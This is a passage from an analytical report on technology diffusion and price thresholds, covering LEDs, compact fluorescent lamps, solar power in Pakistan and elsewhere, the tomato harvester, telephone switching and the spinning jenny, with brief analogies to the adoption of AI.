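LEDs provided about a quarter of the world's installed lighting in 2017. LED sales passed 10 billion units in 2019 and overtook fluorescent lamp sales, according to the IEA's *Lighting*. By 2026 households had yet to upgrade 30% of the world's residential lamps. The IEA puts the LED market share above 85% in China and above 75% in India, and the share of sales at 50–85% across much of Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

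### Price, standards and rebates

Gerke concludes that falling prices were "surely" the most important reason LEDs spread so quickly. This is an expert's judgement, not a statistical estimate, and governments were changing lighting regulations at the same time.

A 2007 US law required household bulbs to become roughly 25% more efficient, and sales of traditional incandescents fell sharply once it took effect in 2012. Manufacturers could comply by selling halogen bulbs, so the law did not force anyone to buy an LED. Removing the cheapest alternative strengthened the case for LEDs, but an LED saved less electricity when it replaced a halogen bulb than when it replaced a traditional incandescent, about 38 watts instead of 50 in the example above.

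A stricter minimum of 45 lumens per watt, due in January 2020, would have amounted to a ban on incandescents, because manufacturers had been unable to develop one that could meet it. The Department of Energy blocked the rule in 2019 and reinstated it in 2022. Retailers had to stop selling less efficient general-purpose bulbs in August 2023, according to Inside Lighting (2026). LEDs had won most of the market by then, so the ban cannot explain their rise. The prospect of a ban may have helped, since the 2007 law had given manufacturers notice that one might come.

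Commercial buildings relied mainly on fluorescent tubes, which the household bulb rules did not cover. Yet in 2020 LEDs made up 47% of installed lamps there, close to the 48% in homes. This suggests that cheaper and better LEDs mattered more than the household rules. The comparison is imperfect because regulators had also restricted some older tubes, and utilities subsidised LEDs for both kinds of customer.

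Rebates work by lowering the price. A $5 rebate on the $12.80 bulb would have cut the household's payback time from 3.4 years to about two years. In India, the government bought LED bulbs in bulk, and the price it paid fell by 80% between 2014 and 2018. The policy helped to bring the price down, so policy and price are not competing explanations for the adoption of LEDs there.

Standards may matter more for the remaining users. The IEA calls standards and labelling key drivers of the global switch to LEDs, and about 110 countries now have minimum standards for lighting. A US rule would raise the minimum for the most common bulbs to more than 120 lumens per watt from July 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Finalizes Efficiency Standards for Lightbulbs to Save Americans Billions*. Many of today's LEDs would not meet that minimum. In July 2026, however, the department proposed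 changes that would make modest efficiency gains harder to regulate, as Inside Lighting reported in *DOE Proposal Could Slow the Pace of Lighting Energy Standards*.

### Why the compact fluorescent lamp spread slowly

Philips released the first compact fluorescent lamp (CFL) in 1980 at a price of at least $12, according to NRDC's *The Untold Story of the CFL*. *Compact Fluorescent Lighting in America* (Sandahl, Gilbride and colleagues, 2006) reports common prices of $25–35 in the mid-1980s, then averages of $19 in 1996, $11 in 1999 and $6 or less in 2003. Yet CFLs made up only about 2% of US bulb sales in 2006.

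On paper, CFLs had been worth buying for years. Suppose a 15-watt CFL replaces a 60-watt incandescent for 1.6 hours a day and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is closer to American prices at the time. The CFL saves about $2.40 a year, including the cost of incandescents no longer needed. If it lasts the advertised 6,000–8,000 hours, or 10–14 years at this rate of use, the $19 bulb pays for itself in about eight years and returns 5–8% a year. The $6 bulb pays for itself in two and a half years and returns nearly 40% a year.

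One possible explanation is that consumers have high discount rates, meaning they value future savings much less than money today. A household with a discount rate of 20% would reject the $19 bulb but should have bought the $6 one. Surveys found strong resistance to the purchase price: in 1993, 70% of respondents in a Southern California Edison study would not pay more than $5. But people who doubted the savings would give the same answer. Poland's experience also counts against this explanation. Polish households were much poorer than American ones and paid similar electricity prices, so the upfront cost should have been a bigger obstacle. Yet CFL use there rose from almost nothing in 1993 to more than 30% in 1998, helped by advertising and a national promotion programme.

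The payback calculation leaves out the poor quality of early CFLs. They hummed, flickered and were slow to light, and most could not be dimmed. A 1993 study found that they would not fit more than 60% of the fixtures in an average home, even with modifications. Half of the people who removed CFLs bought through a 1990 California utility programme felt that the bulbs were not as bright as promised. Buyers could also lose money if a bulb failed early, since one that burned out after 2,000 hours would have saved only about $8, less than half its $19 price.

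However, in *An Examination of the Performance and Acceptance of Compact Fluorescent Bulbs*, Steele analysed one distributor's records of more than 2.1 million sales of CFLs and fixtures between 1994 and 2001. Steele found about 47,000 returns, or 2%, and concluded that buyers were satisfied. But these customers had chosen to buy CFLs, and some dissatisfied ones may have stopped using the bulb without returning it. European adoption rates are better evidence that quality was not the only problem. A study completed in 1996 found CFLs in 56% of Dutch households and 50% of German ones, compared with under 10% in the United States. Europe's higher electricity prices and coordinated promotion probably account for part of that difference.

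Many Americans also knew little about the bulbs or paid no attention to running costs. Studies of three utilities in 1992 and 1993 found that 40% of customers had never heard of CFLs and that the rest consistently underestimated the savings. Habit mattered too. In a 2004 report on the Pacific Northwest, 26% of those surveyed had gone back to buying incandescents even though they had been satisfied with CFLs. Neither poor quality nor a high discount rate easily explains that.

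Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, ran two randomised experiments to test how information affects people's choice of light bulb. One measured how the same people's choices changed after they learned what each bulb would cost to run. The results suggested that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may benefit consumers, but that inattention and poor information alone do not justify a ban on incandescents. Some people evidently preferred incandescents even when they knew the costs.

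Poor quality was probably the main reason for the slow adoption of CFLs in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the bulbs were bulky and unreliable and the financial return was modest. By 2003 the bulbs were better and the return was very high, so inattention, habit and the CFL's bad reputation are more likely causes. CFLs did eventually spread, and in 2015 they were the main type of bulb in 32% of homes. LEDs then offered better light as well as lower prices, so their success does not show that a price cut alone would have been enough.

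The CFL looked like a bargain to anyone who compared only prices and wattages. AI can look like a bargain too if a buyer compares inference cost with wages and leaves out the cost of review.

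## Solar power

Solar power is one of the best-documented cases of a technology that reached mass use as its own cost fell. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). By 2025 importers in Pakistan were paying about 8 cents a watt for panels. But governments paid for many of the sales that brought the cost down, so low prices were partly a result of deployment and not only a cause of it.

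### From satellites to rooftops

Satellites were the first real market for the silicon solar cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954. They began using solar power in 1958 and had few other ways to get electricity for years at a time. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005) reports that the US space programme was still almost the only customer that could afford solar panels in the early 1970s. In 1974 satellites made up 96% of the market, and their panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt as panels for the ground.

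Quality explained part of that difference. Satellite panels had to be small and efficient enough to fit in a rocket, and some had to work for 20 years without maintenance. Manufacturers built the earliest ground panels from cells that had failed the standards for space, and in the mid-1970s these panels lasted only six months to two years on average. They were still worth buying for remote telephone equipment and navigation buoys, which had no grid connection. By 1979, ground uses made up 64% of the market.

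Homes with a grid connection already had much cheaper electricity, so solar power needed government support to compete there. Japan began subsidising commercial uses in 1980 and rooftop systems in the 1990s. A German law of 2000 introduced generous feed-in tariffs, which guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers entered the world market in about 2007 and expanded rapidly.

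Each new group of customers had a lower break-even price than the one before. In the table, the 1956 figure is in 2013 dollars. The next three are production costs in 2015 dollars from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). The last is an import price from *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026).

| Year | Cost or price per watt | Typical new customers around that time |
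|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $1,910 | Satellites |
| 1980 | $29.07 | Remote telephone equipment and navigation buoys |
| 2001 | $4.08 | Subsidised rooftops in Japan and Germany |
| 2012 | $1.08 | Subsidised rooftops and solar farms in many countries |
| 2025 | about $0.08 | Homes, farms and factories in Pakistan |

### The experience curve

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made:

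new cost = old cost × (new cumulative production ÷ old cumulative production)^(−*b*)

The exponent *b* determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The resulting reduction, 1 − 2^(−*b*), is called the learning rate. Solar power's learning rate has averaged about 20% for much of the past 40 years, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict*, an article on the Grubb review. A 20% learning rate corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

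Suppose manufacturers have made 100 gigawatts of panels in total, and a panel costs $1.00 a watt. Once they have made 200 gigawatts, the cost is

$1.00 × 2^(−0.32) = $0.80 a watt

The next doubling, to 400 gigawatts, lowers the cost to $0.64. This doubling requires another 200 gigawatts of production, twice as much as the first, so the cost falls at a steady yearly rate only if production grows exponentially.

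Small differences in the learning rate have large effects on a forecast. Nemet compared the two most comprehensive surveys of panel prices and found a learning rate of 26% in one and 17% in the other. If the industry grew by 15% a year, panels would reach $0.30 a watt in 2039 at the higher rate and in 2067 at the lower one.

A change in customers can also look like technical progress on an experience curve. The average price of a panel fell by about two thirds between 1975 and 1979. In Nemet's model, improvements in production explained less than half of that fall, and most of the rest came from the shift in sales from expensive satellite panels to cheaper ones for use on the ground.

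### Why panels became cheaper

Nemet and, separately, Kavlak and colleagues broke down the cost of a panel into its technical causes, such as the amount of silicon it contains and the share of sunlight it converts into electricity. They calculated how much a change in each cause contributed to the fall in cost. The table gives their results as percentages of the total fall in each period.

| Cause | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 2001–2012 |
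|---|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 36% |
| More efficient panels | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper silicon | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per panel | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers (slices of silicon) | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Fewer rejects | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Cheaper glass, frames and other materials | – | 22% | 14% |

The two studies differ most on how much larger factories lowered costs before 2001. Nemet applied the savings from larger factories to the whole cost of a panel, while Kavlak and colleagues applied them only to costs other than materials. Nemet also left out materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues' approach seems more realistic, but both studies rely on patchy data from the industry's early years.

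Both studies found that learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve through repetition, played a small part in the falling cost of panels. Kavlak and colleagues attributed 59% of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing. Nemet noted that panel manufacturers had made only 6 of the 16 advances in record laboratory efficiency since 1980. Most of the others came from universities, which had no experience of mass production. Mitsubishi made no panels in 1997 but 12 megawatts' worth in 2000. Cumulative production therefore predicts the cost of solar panels well, but mostly because it rises with research and factory size.

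Kavlak and colleagues estimated that policies to expand the market, such as feed-in tariffs, accounted for about 60% of the fall in cost. They reached this figure by adding all the gains from scale and learning by doing to half the gains from research, assuming that companies did half the research. If company research had contributed nothing, the share would be about a third. Even that may be too high, because factories grew partly to serve customers who needed no subsidy.

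Chinese manufacturing came late but mattered a great deal for deployment. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) attributes only 0.05% of the fall in cost since 1957 to China. The share is small because the paper measures the fall in dollars, and nearly all of the dollar decline came before 2006. The paper also estimates that the cost has fallen about 10,000-fold, with China accounting for a factor of about five. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving counts equally, that is about a sixth of the total. This fivefold drop made panels affordable for most of today's buyers.

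### How deployment and price affect each other

In the simplest threshold model, the cost falls regardless of sales, but on an experience curve it falls only if people buy. Suppose panels cost $4 a watt and most households would pay $1. With a learning rate of 20%, meaning that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, it reaches $1 after about 6.2 doublings, a 74-fold increase in cumulative production. If nobody buys at prices between $1 and $4, production stops and the cost never reaches $1. Sales for satellites and remote telephone equipment supported the industry when prices were very high, and subsidies then supported it while few customers would have paid the full cost.

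However, it is difficult to prove that the extra sales caused the cost to fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, a learning rate of 20% implies that the cost fell by about 11% a year:

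1 − 1.44^(−0.32) ≈ 0.11

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that solar costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. The experience curve fits this decline well, but so does the generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of sales. The two give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two models' forecast errors across many technologies and found that they were highly correlated.

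If costs fall with time alone, the German and Japanese subsidies made little difference to when solar became affordable, but if costs fall with production, a lack of subsidies could have delayed it by decades. The Grubb review concluded that deployment does bring costs down. The work of Kavlak and colleagues helps explain why, since companies would not have built thousand-megawatt factories without a large market. University research might have continued without the subsidies. Solar power therefore reached its price thresholds partly because of policy, but nobody can say with confidence how much later it would have reached them otherwise.

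### Why there was no single moment of grid parity

Grid parity is the point at which solar electricity costs no more than electricity from the grid. It arrived at different times for different users, because both costs vary from place to place. The usual measure of solar cost is the levelised cost, which spreads the cost of a system over all the electricity it will produce:

levelised cost = (investment × yearly financing rate + yearly maintenance) ÷ yearly output

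The financing rate covers both repayment and the investors' return. Suppose a system costs $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity and $10 a year to maintain. The table shows the cost per kilowatt-hour in sunny and cloudy countries with cheap and expensive finance.

| | Financing rate of 6% a year | Financing rate of 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (1,800 kilowatt-hours a year) | 3.9 cents | 7.2 cents |
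| Cloudy (1,000 kilowatt-hours a year) | 7.0 cents | 13.0 cents |

The same panels produce electricity at about the same cost in a cloudy country with cheap finance as in a sunny one with expensive finance. Across the countries in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data for 2022, differences in output, mainly due to sunshine, accounted for about half of the variation in solar costs, and financing and investment costs for about a quarter each.

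Way and colleagues found that solar costs take less than a decade to fall by as much as the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of costs across places at any one time. If those costs follow a log-normal distribution, the middle 80% of places would cross a common price threshold within about eight years of each other. In practice, the threshold depends on what solar power replaces. A household with rooftop panels avoids paying the retail price of electricity, which includes the cost of the grid, while a solar farm competes with the wholesale price. A farmer without a grid connection compares solar with diesel.

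The value of solar panels also depends on how households are paid for surplus electricity. Under net metering, a household can offset each unit it sends to the grid against a unit it takes later, so its midday surplus is worth the full retail price. Without net metering, the same panels may be worth much less to a family that is out all day. The levelised cost does not capture this difference because it counts a unit of electricity the same at noon as at night.

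### Pakistan's solar boom

Pakistan's adoption of solar power looks like a case of abrupt deployment triggered by price. In *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy*, Jones, Imran and colleagues (2026) estimate that small-scale solar supplied 10% of the country's electricity in the year to June 2023 and 28% in the year to June 2025. Between those dates, homes, farms and businesses installed 27 gigawatts of solar, as much as the capacity of all the country's operating coal, gas and oil plants. pv magazine (2026) reported an estimate that 51 gigawatts were in operation by March 2026.

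Solar became cheaper while grid electricity became more expensive. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay report that grid prices rose by about 155% between 2021 and 2024, as the government withdrew subsidies and consumers paid for power stations that earned money whether or not they ran. The price of imported panels fell from $0.35 a watt in 2017 to about $0.08 in 2025. That cut the cost of panels for an average 2.4-kilowatt household system from $840 to $192. Rooftop solar came to cost about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while heavy users paid 10–18 cents for grid electricity.

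Whether the boom counts as abrupt depends on the share of Pakistan's electricity that small-scale solar eventually supplies. A logistic curve through the two estimates gives a 10–90 time of 7 years if that share is 100%, 4.5 years if it is 40%, and 2.6 years if it is 30%. A final share of 30% looks too low, because capacity kept growing quickly after June 2025. The national rise was therefore very fast but probably not abrupt under the three-year convention.

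Solar pumps went from almost none of Pakistan's irrigation tubewells in 2022 to 61% in 2025, while the share of diesel pumps fell from 79% to 28%. The implied time from 10% to 90% adoption is 2.6 years if "almost none" means 1%, and 3.9 years if it means 5%. Farmers were replacing an expensive fuel, and most of their solar systems needed no grid connection. Subsidies and special loans also helped many farmers buy the pumps.

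Several other changes encouraged people to buy panels:

- Power cuts made solar attractive even to users who would have saved little money. Customers of one large distribution company lost power for about 50 hours in the year to June 2025, and several other companies did considerably worse.
- Panels were exempt from import duty and sales tax until 2025.
- New levies made it more expensive for factories to generate their own electricity from gas.
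- Net metering rewarded early buyers until the regulator replaced it with a less generous system in February 2026.

The combination of cheap panels, expensive electricity and an unreliable grid best fits the evidence on Pakistan's solar boom. Net metering cannot explain most of the boom, because only 5.3 gigawatts, about a sixth of the estimated total, used it by April 2025. Cheap panels alone are not enough either, because other countries could buy them too. China's exports of panels to the global south roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to Carbon Brief, while Pakistan's imports doubled in 2024 alone.

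The boom also reinforced itself. As people bought less electricity from the grid, the remaining customers had to cover more of its fixed costs, which gave them more reason to install solar. By December 2024 the government estimated that users of net metering had shifted $563 million of costs onto others. Solar deployment in Pakistan therefore raised the price of grid electricity, an effect that an experience curve leaves out because it tracks only the price of the new technology.

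Much of the new electricity added to total consumption rather than replacing existing supply. Pakistan's total electricity use rose by 21% in two years, while generation for the grid fell by only 3%. Homes used more fans and air conditioners, and the number of tubewells grew by 16%. A threshold based only on the cost of existing uses would not have accounted for this demand.

pv magazine (2026) reported that the speed of the change surprised grid operators. Official statistics largely missed it, so researchers had to estimate capacity from satellite images, a survey of 5,300 homes and businesses, and Chinese customs records. Their estimates ranged from 27.5 to 38 gigawatts, with total imports of 47 gigawatts as an upper limit. Users could buy a few panels at a time without waiting for a utility or ministry to reorganise anything. AI tools that workers can adopt without their employer's help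 could spread in a similar way and be just as hard to count.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Influential forecasters repeatedly underestimated solar power. Way and colleagues show that the International Energy Agency's projections of solar costs were consistently too high, even in scenarios that assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation. Carbon Brief reports that deployment was also well above the agency's earlier forecasts.

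Models that combine the economy and the climate did no better. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. That compounds to an 80% reduction over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. The modellers did not intend their scenarios as forecasts, though governments used them to plan. Many of the models limited how fast solar could grow and set a minimum cost, which actual costs repeatedly fell below.

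A 2010 forecast that simply extrapolated an experience curve came closer to the actual cost in 2020 than any of the projections from the agency or the climate models. To test the method more widely, researchers took data on 50 technologies and forecast costs from past dates, using only the cost data available at each date. Across about 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

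These back-tests support forecasts of cost more than forecasts of deployment. When Way and colleagues tested experience curves on solar power, they gave the model the amount of solar that people later installed, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Their cost forecast is also wide, with a 95% range of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050 if the world moves quickly to clean energy.

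Experience curves also produced forecasts in the 1970s that were too optimistic, because the fall in price slowed in about 1980. Detailed engineering models can be wrong too. In 2005 Nemet used one to test an industry target of $1 a watt by 2050, and found that meeting it would take 45 years of growth at 11% a year. By 2012, panels cost about $1 a watt to make. In the model, the cost could not reach $0.10 a watt by 2050 even with an extremely large expansion of solar power, yet Pakistan was importing panels for less than that by 2025. A glut of Chinese panels helped to push prices that low, so those prices may not fully reflect the cost of production.

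### What still limits solar power

Solar deployment is still growing roughly exponentially. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, estimates its long-run growth at about 30% a year and finds that model estimates of when it will level off are statistically unreliable. Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant departure from exponential growth in data published in November 2026. They calculated that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then.

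Panels are now a minor part of the cost of many systems. In 2023 they cost about $260 per kilowatt, while mounting, wiring, installation and permits cost $300–900. If the rest cost $600, free panels would lower the total by only 30%. But these other costs have fallen about as fast as panel prices since 1990, and in countries where they are high, they tend to move towards the world average within five to seven years. High interest rates may last longer, and poorer countries usually pay the most to borrow.

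Solar power also needs storage or another source of electricity at night. Batteries are becoming cheaper, and TaiyangNews' *Pakistan BESS Imports Surge 220% To 4.6 GWh In 2025* reports that Pakistan imported more battery storage in 2025 than in the previous seven years combined. With a medium-sized battery, solar electricity costs a Pakistani home about half as much as grid electricity. But many households cannot afford the initial purchase, and most cooking and heating still relies on gas, wood and other biomass.

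The grid can become an obstacle. In Pakistan, electricity flowing back from rooftop panels has overloaded local lines and burned out transformers, and distribution companies must pay for repairs while losing revenue as customers leave. Skilled labour is also scarce. By early 2025 the country had certified only 689 installers, although it had recorded more than 143,000 installations in the previous eight months.

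## Labour-saving machines and surveys of many technologies

Oil recovery, LED lamps and solar panels are familiar examples because price plainly mattered in each. Cases chosen for that reason can show how a price change affects deployment, but not how often it does. Suppose 100 technologies become cheaper than what they replace, ten of them spread within a few years, and historians write mostly about those ten. Readers would think that crossing a price threshold almost always leads to rapid use, although it did so in only ten of the 100 cases.

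Machines that replaced workers are a useful check because, like much of AI, they mostly save wages. These cases still have the selection problem. Historians wrote about the tomato harvester because it spread so fast, and about telephone switching because it spread so slowly. Surveys of many technologies are less prone to this bias, though none measures exactly what a forecaster wants to know.

### The tomato harvester

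From 1942 to 1964 the bracero programme brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary permits. The US government ended it hoping to improve pay and employment for American farm workers, and so excluded almost half a million braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had employed few or none, and found no detectable effect on the farm labour market. An earlier version of their paper estimates that hourly wages would have fallen by 3.6 cents in 1965 dollars (standard error 4.3 cents) in a state whose seasonal workers had all been Mexican.

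If farmers had kept working the same way with fewer workers, wages should have risen. Clemens and colleagues conclude that farmers instead adopted suitable machines where they existed, and grew less of crops such as lettuce and asparagus, for which there were none.

California's processing tomatoes, grown for sauce and ketchup, are the clearest example. In 1949 the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the University of California, Davis, began to develop a harvester and a tomato to go with it. The machine cut the whole plant, shook off the fruit and carried it past workers who sorted it by hand. For ten years the tomatoes either burst or would not come off the vine. According to de la Peña (2013), Hanna and Lorenzen found a working combination in 1959 with a thick-skinned oval tomato called the VF-145.

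The table shows the share of California's crop that growers picked by machine. The figures come from de la Peña, The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* and the California Department of Food and Agriculture.

| Year | Share of the crop picked by machine |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | about 1% |
| 1964 | 3% |
| 1965 | 20–25% |
| 1966 | 70% |
| 1968 | 95% |
| 1970 | almost 100% |

The 10–90 time was about three years (2.7 if the points are connected with logistic curves, 3.2 with straight lines). This is one of very few documented cases that meet the convention for abrupt deployment or come within a few months of it.

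The end of the bracero programme made the tomato harvester more valuable, because growers could no longer count on finding enough people to pick the crop by hand. The machine had not suddenly become cheaper. Recorded wages hardly moved, so a forecaster waiting for them to rise would have missed what triggered adoption. However, the wage data cover all farm work in a state and could hide a rise for tomato pickers.

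The machine was also becoming reliable at about the same time. In the first year of mass production, nearly every harvester had to go back to the workshop, and growers had to learn new ways of planting, watering and weeding so that the whole field ripened at once. Part of the delay before 1965 therefore occurred because the technology was not ready. Growers in Ohio, who had employed almost no braceros, took up the same harvester more slowly, which suggests that the loss of workers also mattered in California. But Midwestern farms tended to be smaller, which made large machines less suitable.

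Farm size mattered a great deal. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, reports that picking a ton of tomatoes took 5.3 hours of labour by hand and 2.9 hours with the early machines. One advertisement featured a grower who had harvested 4,290 tons in 36 days. If labour cost $1.50 an hour, the machine saved that grower

4,290 tons × 2.4 hours × $1.50 ≈ $15,400 a season

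De la Peña puts the price of a harvester at $50,000 to $200,000, so even the cheapest would have taken more than three seasons to pay for itself. A grower with a tenth as many tomatoes would have saved only about $1,500 a season, too little to justify buying one. Many such growers never switched, and by 1967 most of the farmers who had grown tomatoes in 1960 had dropped out. Production had moved to larger farms around Fresno. The share of the crop harvested by machine rose abruptly partly because the growers with the lowest break-even prices left the business.

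Other crops changed much less. The Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, reports that the average harvest labour per acre across all horticultural crops had fallen by only 20% by 1976. In Florida in 1971–72, even tomatoes were cheaper to pick by hand if they were sold fresh. Hand picking cost $28 a ton and machine picking about $33, and hand picking remained cheaper at any wage up to $1.60 an hour. Florida's orange growers tried several harvesters, but ripe oranges cling to the branch and the machines damaged the trees. According to Huffman, machine harvesting there peaked at about 7% of the acreage in 2008–09.

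San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that, after the loss of the braceros, new technology increased sharply for the crops that had depended most on their labour. The loss therefore prompted research into new machines as well as deployment of those that were ready, such as the tomato harvester. A study of the tomato alone would miss the crops that had to wait for a machine.

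### Telephone switching

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a cable into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that did this automatically. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

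In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) tried to explain why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. AT&T had access to capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. It also had a strong reason to automate, because manual switching in large cities became slower, less accurate and more expensive as the network grew. The cause was the number of possible connections, which for *Q* subscribers is *Q*(*Q* − 1) ÷ 2 and passes one billion at about 45,000 subscribers. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce.

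For much of the first 30 years, the machine was good enough for small exchanges but not for large cities. Small independent companies used Strowger's system, especially in rural areas where paying an operator to work through the night was hard to justify. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found no real savings and no improvement in service. Around 1917 its engineers concluded that automatic switching could match human operators on speed and errors in large cities, and would reduce the number of operators needed by 70–80%.

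AT&T also had to change almost everything connected to the switchboard. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble. Callers asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial and let callers dial the first three letters of the name. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and lessons in dialling. Exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes new buildings, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

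Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. A company carries out several activities, all of which depend on one central task, such as switching calls. The cost of each activity is

1 − ½*α* × (number of its two tasks automated) − *β* (only if both tasks use the same method)

The two tasks are the activity's own work and the central task. Automating either one saves ½*α*, and using matching methods for both saves *β*. Suppose *α* is $0.20 and *β* is $0.15. With people doing everything, the activity costs 85 cents. If the company automates only the central task, it saves 10 cents but loses the 15-cent benefit of matching methods, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates both, the cost falls to 65 cents.

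On these numbers, the company should reject the switching machine even if it were free. In general, whenever *β* is greater than ½*α*, no cut in the machine's price makes it worth automating the central task alone. Automation is then worthwhile only if the company also changes the other activities and the total savings cover the cost of all the new equipment. Comparing the machine's price with the wages it replaces would not reveal this obstacle.

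The model explains the late start better than the slow spread afterwards. AT&T had converted 32% of its system to dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A logistic curve through those two points implies that going from 10% to 90% took about 38 years. The true figure is probably closer to 30 years, because the Depression slowed conversion in the 1930s and the curve would put 10% use in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones.

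City size accounts for much of the difference in when cities switched to dial telephone service. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for announcements of the switch and combined them with company records and the census. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly converted, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101–500 and 7% of the rest. Places where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, did not convert earlier.

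In their account, savings from automatic switching rise with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. If the equipment costs the same everywhere, the spread of break-even prices (*s*) is twice the spread of city sizes, which doubles the 10–90 time. If the cost falls 20% a year, a spread of 1.5 in city sizes would give a 10–90 time of 34 years instead of 17. Price thresholds help explain the history of telephone switching, but they were so far apart that deployment was gradual.

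AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its interest in saving money, but regulators also let it earn a return on its equipment, which rewarded investment in machines. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephone service, were also slow to automate. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991. AT&T's unusual structure is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it automated slowly.

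Feigenbaum and Gross see the same division in AI, between uses that fit into an existing process, such as detecting fraudulent payments, and uses that require a new one, such as drug discovery. They found faster adoption of the first kind in the literature they reviewed, but their review predates today's AI agents, which can take over several connected tasks at once.

### The spinning jenny

In the mid-1760s, James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many cotton threads at once. It quickly replaced the spinning wheel in Britain but spread very slowly in France and not at all in India. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that this was because wages were high enough for the machine to pay for itself in Britain but not in France or India.

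A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings. An English spinner in the late 1780s could earn 6¼ pence a day, so a jenny cost about 134 days' pay. Allen estimates that wages relative to the cost of capital were up to two and a half times higher in England than in France. At roughly that ratio, the jenny would have cost a French spinner about 320 days' pay.

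Suppose a jenny triples what a spinner can make in a day, lasts ten years and costs a tenth of its price each year to maintain. A spinner who used to work 100 days a year can now make the same amount of yarn in 33. In England, the machine saves 67 days' pay a year and maintenance costs 13 days' pay, so the annual return on the purchase is about 38%. In France, the saving is the same but maintenance costs 32 days' pay, and the return is less than 2%. A difference in wages can therefore decide whether a machine is worth buying, even when both countries know how to make it.

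In *Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) object to the assumption that spinners would work less rather than produce more, because a family that had bought an expensive machine would have good reason to keep using it. The table extends the example to a spinner who still works 100 days, makes three times as much yarn and sells it at the old price.

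| | Yearly return in England | Yearly return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Same yarn, fewer days | 38% | under 2% |
| Same days, three times the yarn | about 140% | about 50% |

If spinners kept working the same hours, the jenny was worth buying in both countries, so wages alone cannot explain why the French were slow to adopt it. The second row overstates the gain from buying a jenny if many people bought one, because the extra yarn would have lowered the price. The size of the market may have mattered as much as wages, because where more people could afford cotton cloth, spinners could sell more yarn before its price fell.

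Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider questioned the wage figures in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019). Their records show that women and children who spun by hand earned little, and that their pay did not rise much before the jenny appeared. If an English spinner earned 4 pence a day, the return in the first row would drop from 38% to about 17%. That return could still justify buying a jenny, but the lower wage weakens the claim that unusually expensive labour led Hargreaves to invent one.

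The first jennies had 12 spindles, but by 1780 workshops were using jennies with 80 or more, and by 1790 these had displaced the small cottage machines. As with the reaper, some of the growth in use came from a better machine. The case shows that a threshold can differ between countries, but the disputed figures are too uncertain to show that the jenny would have been unprofitable in France.

### Adoption lags across countries

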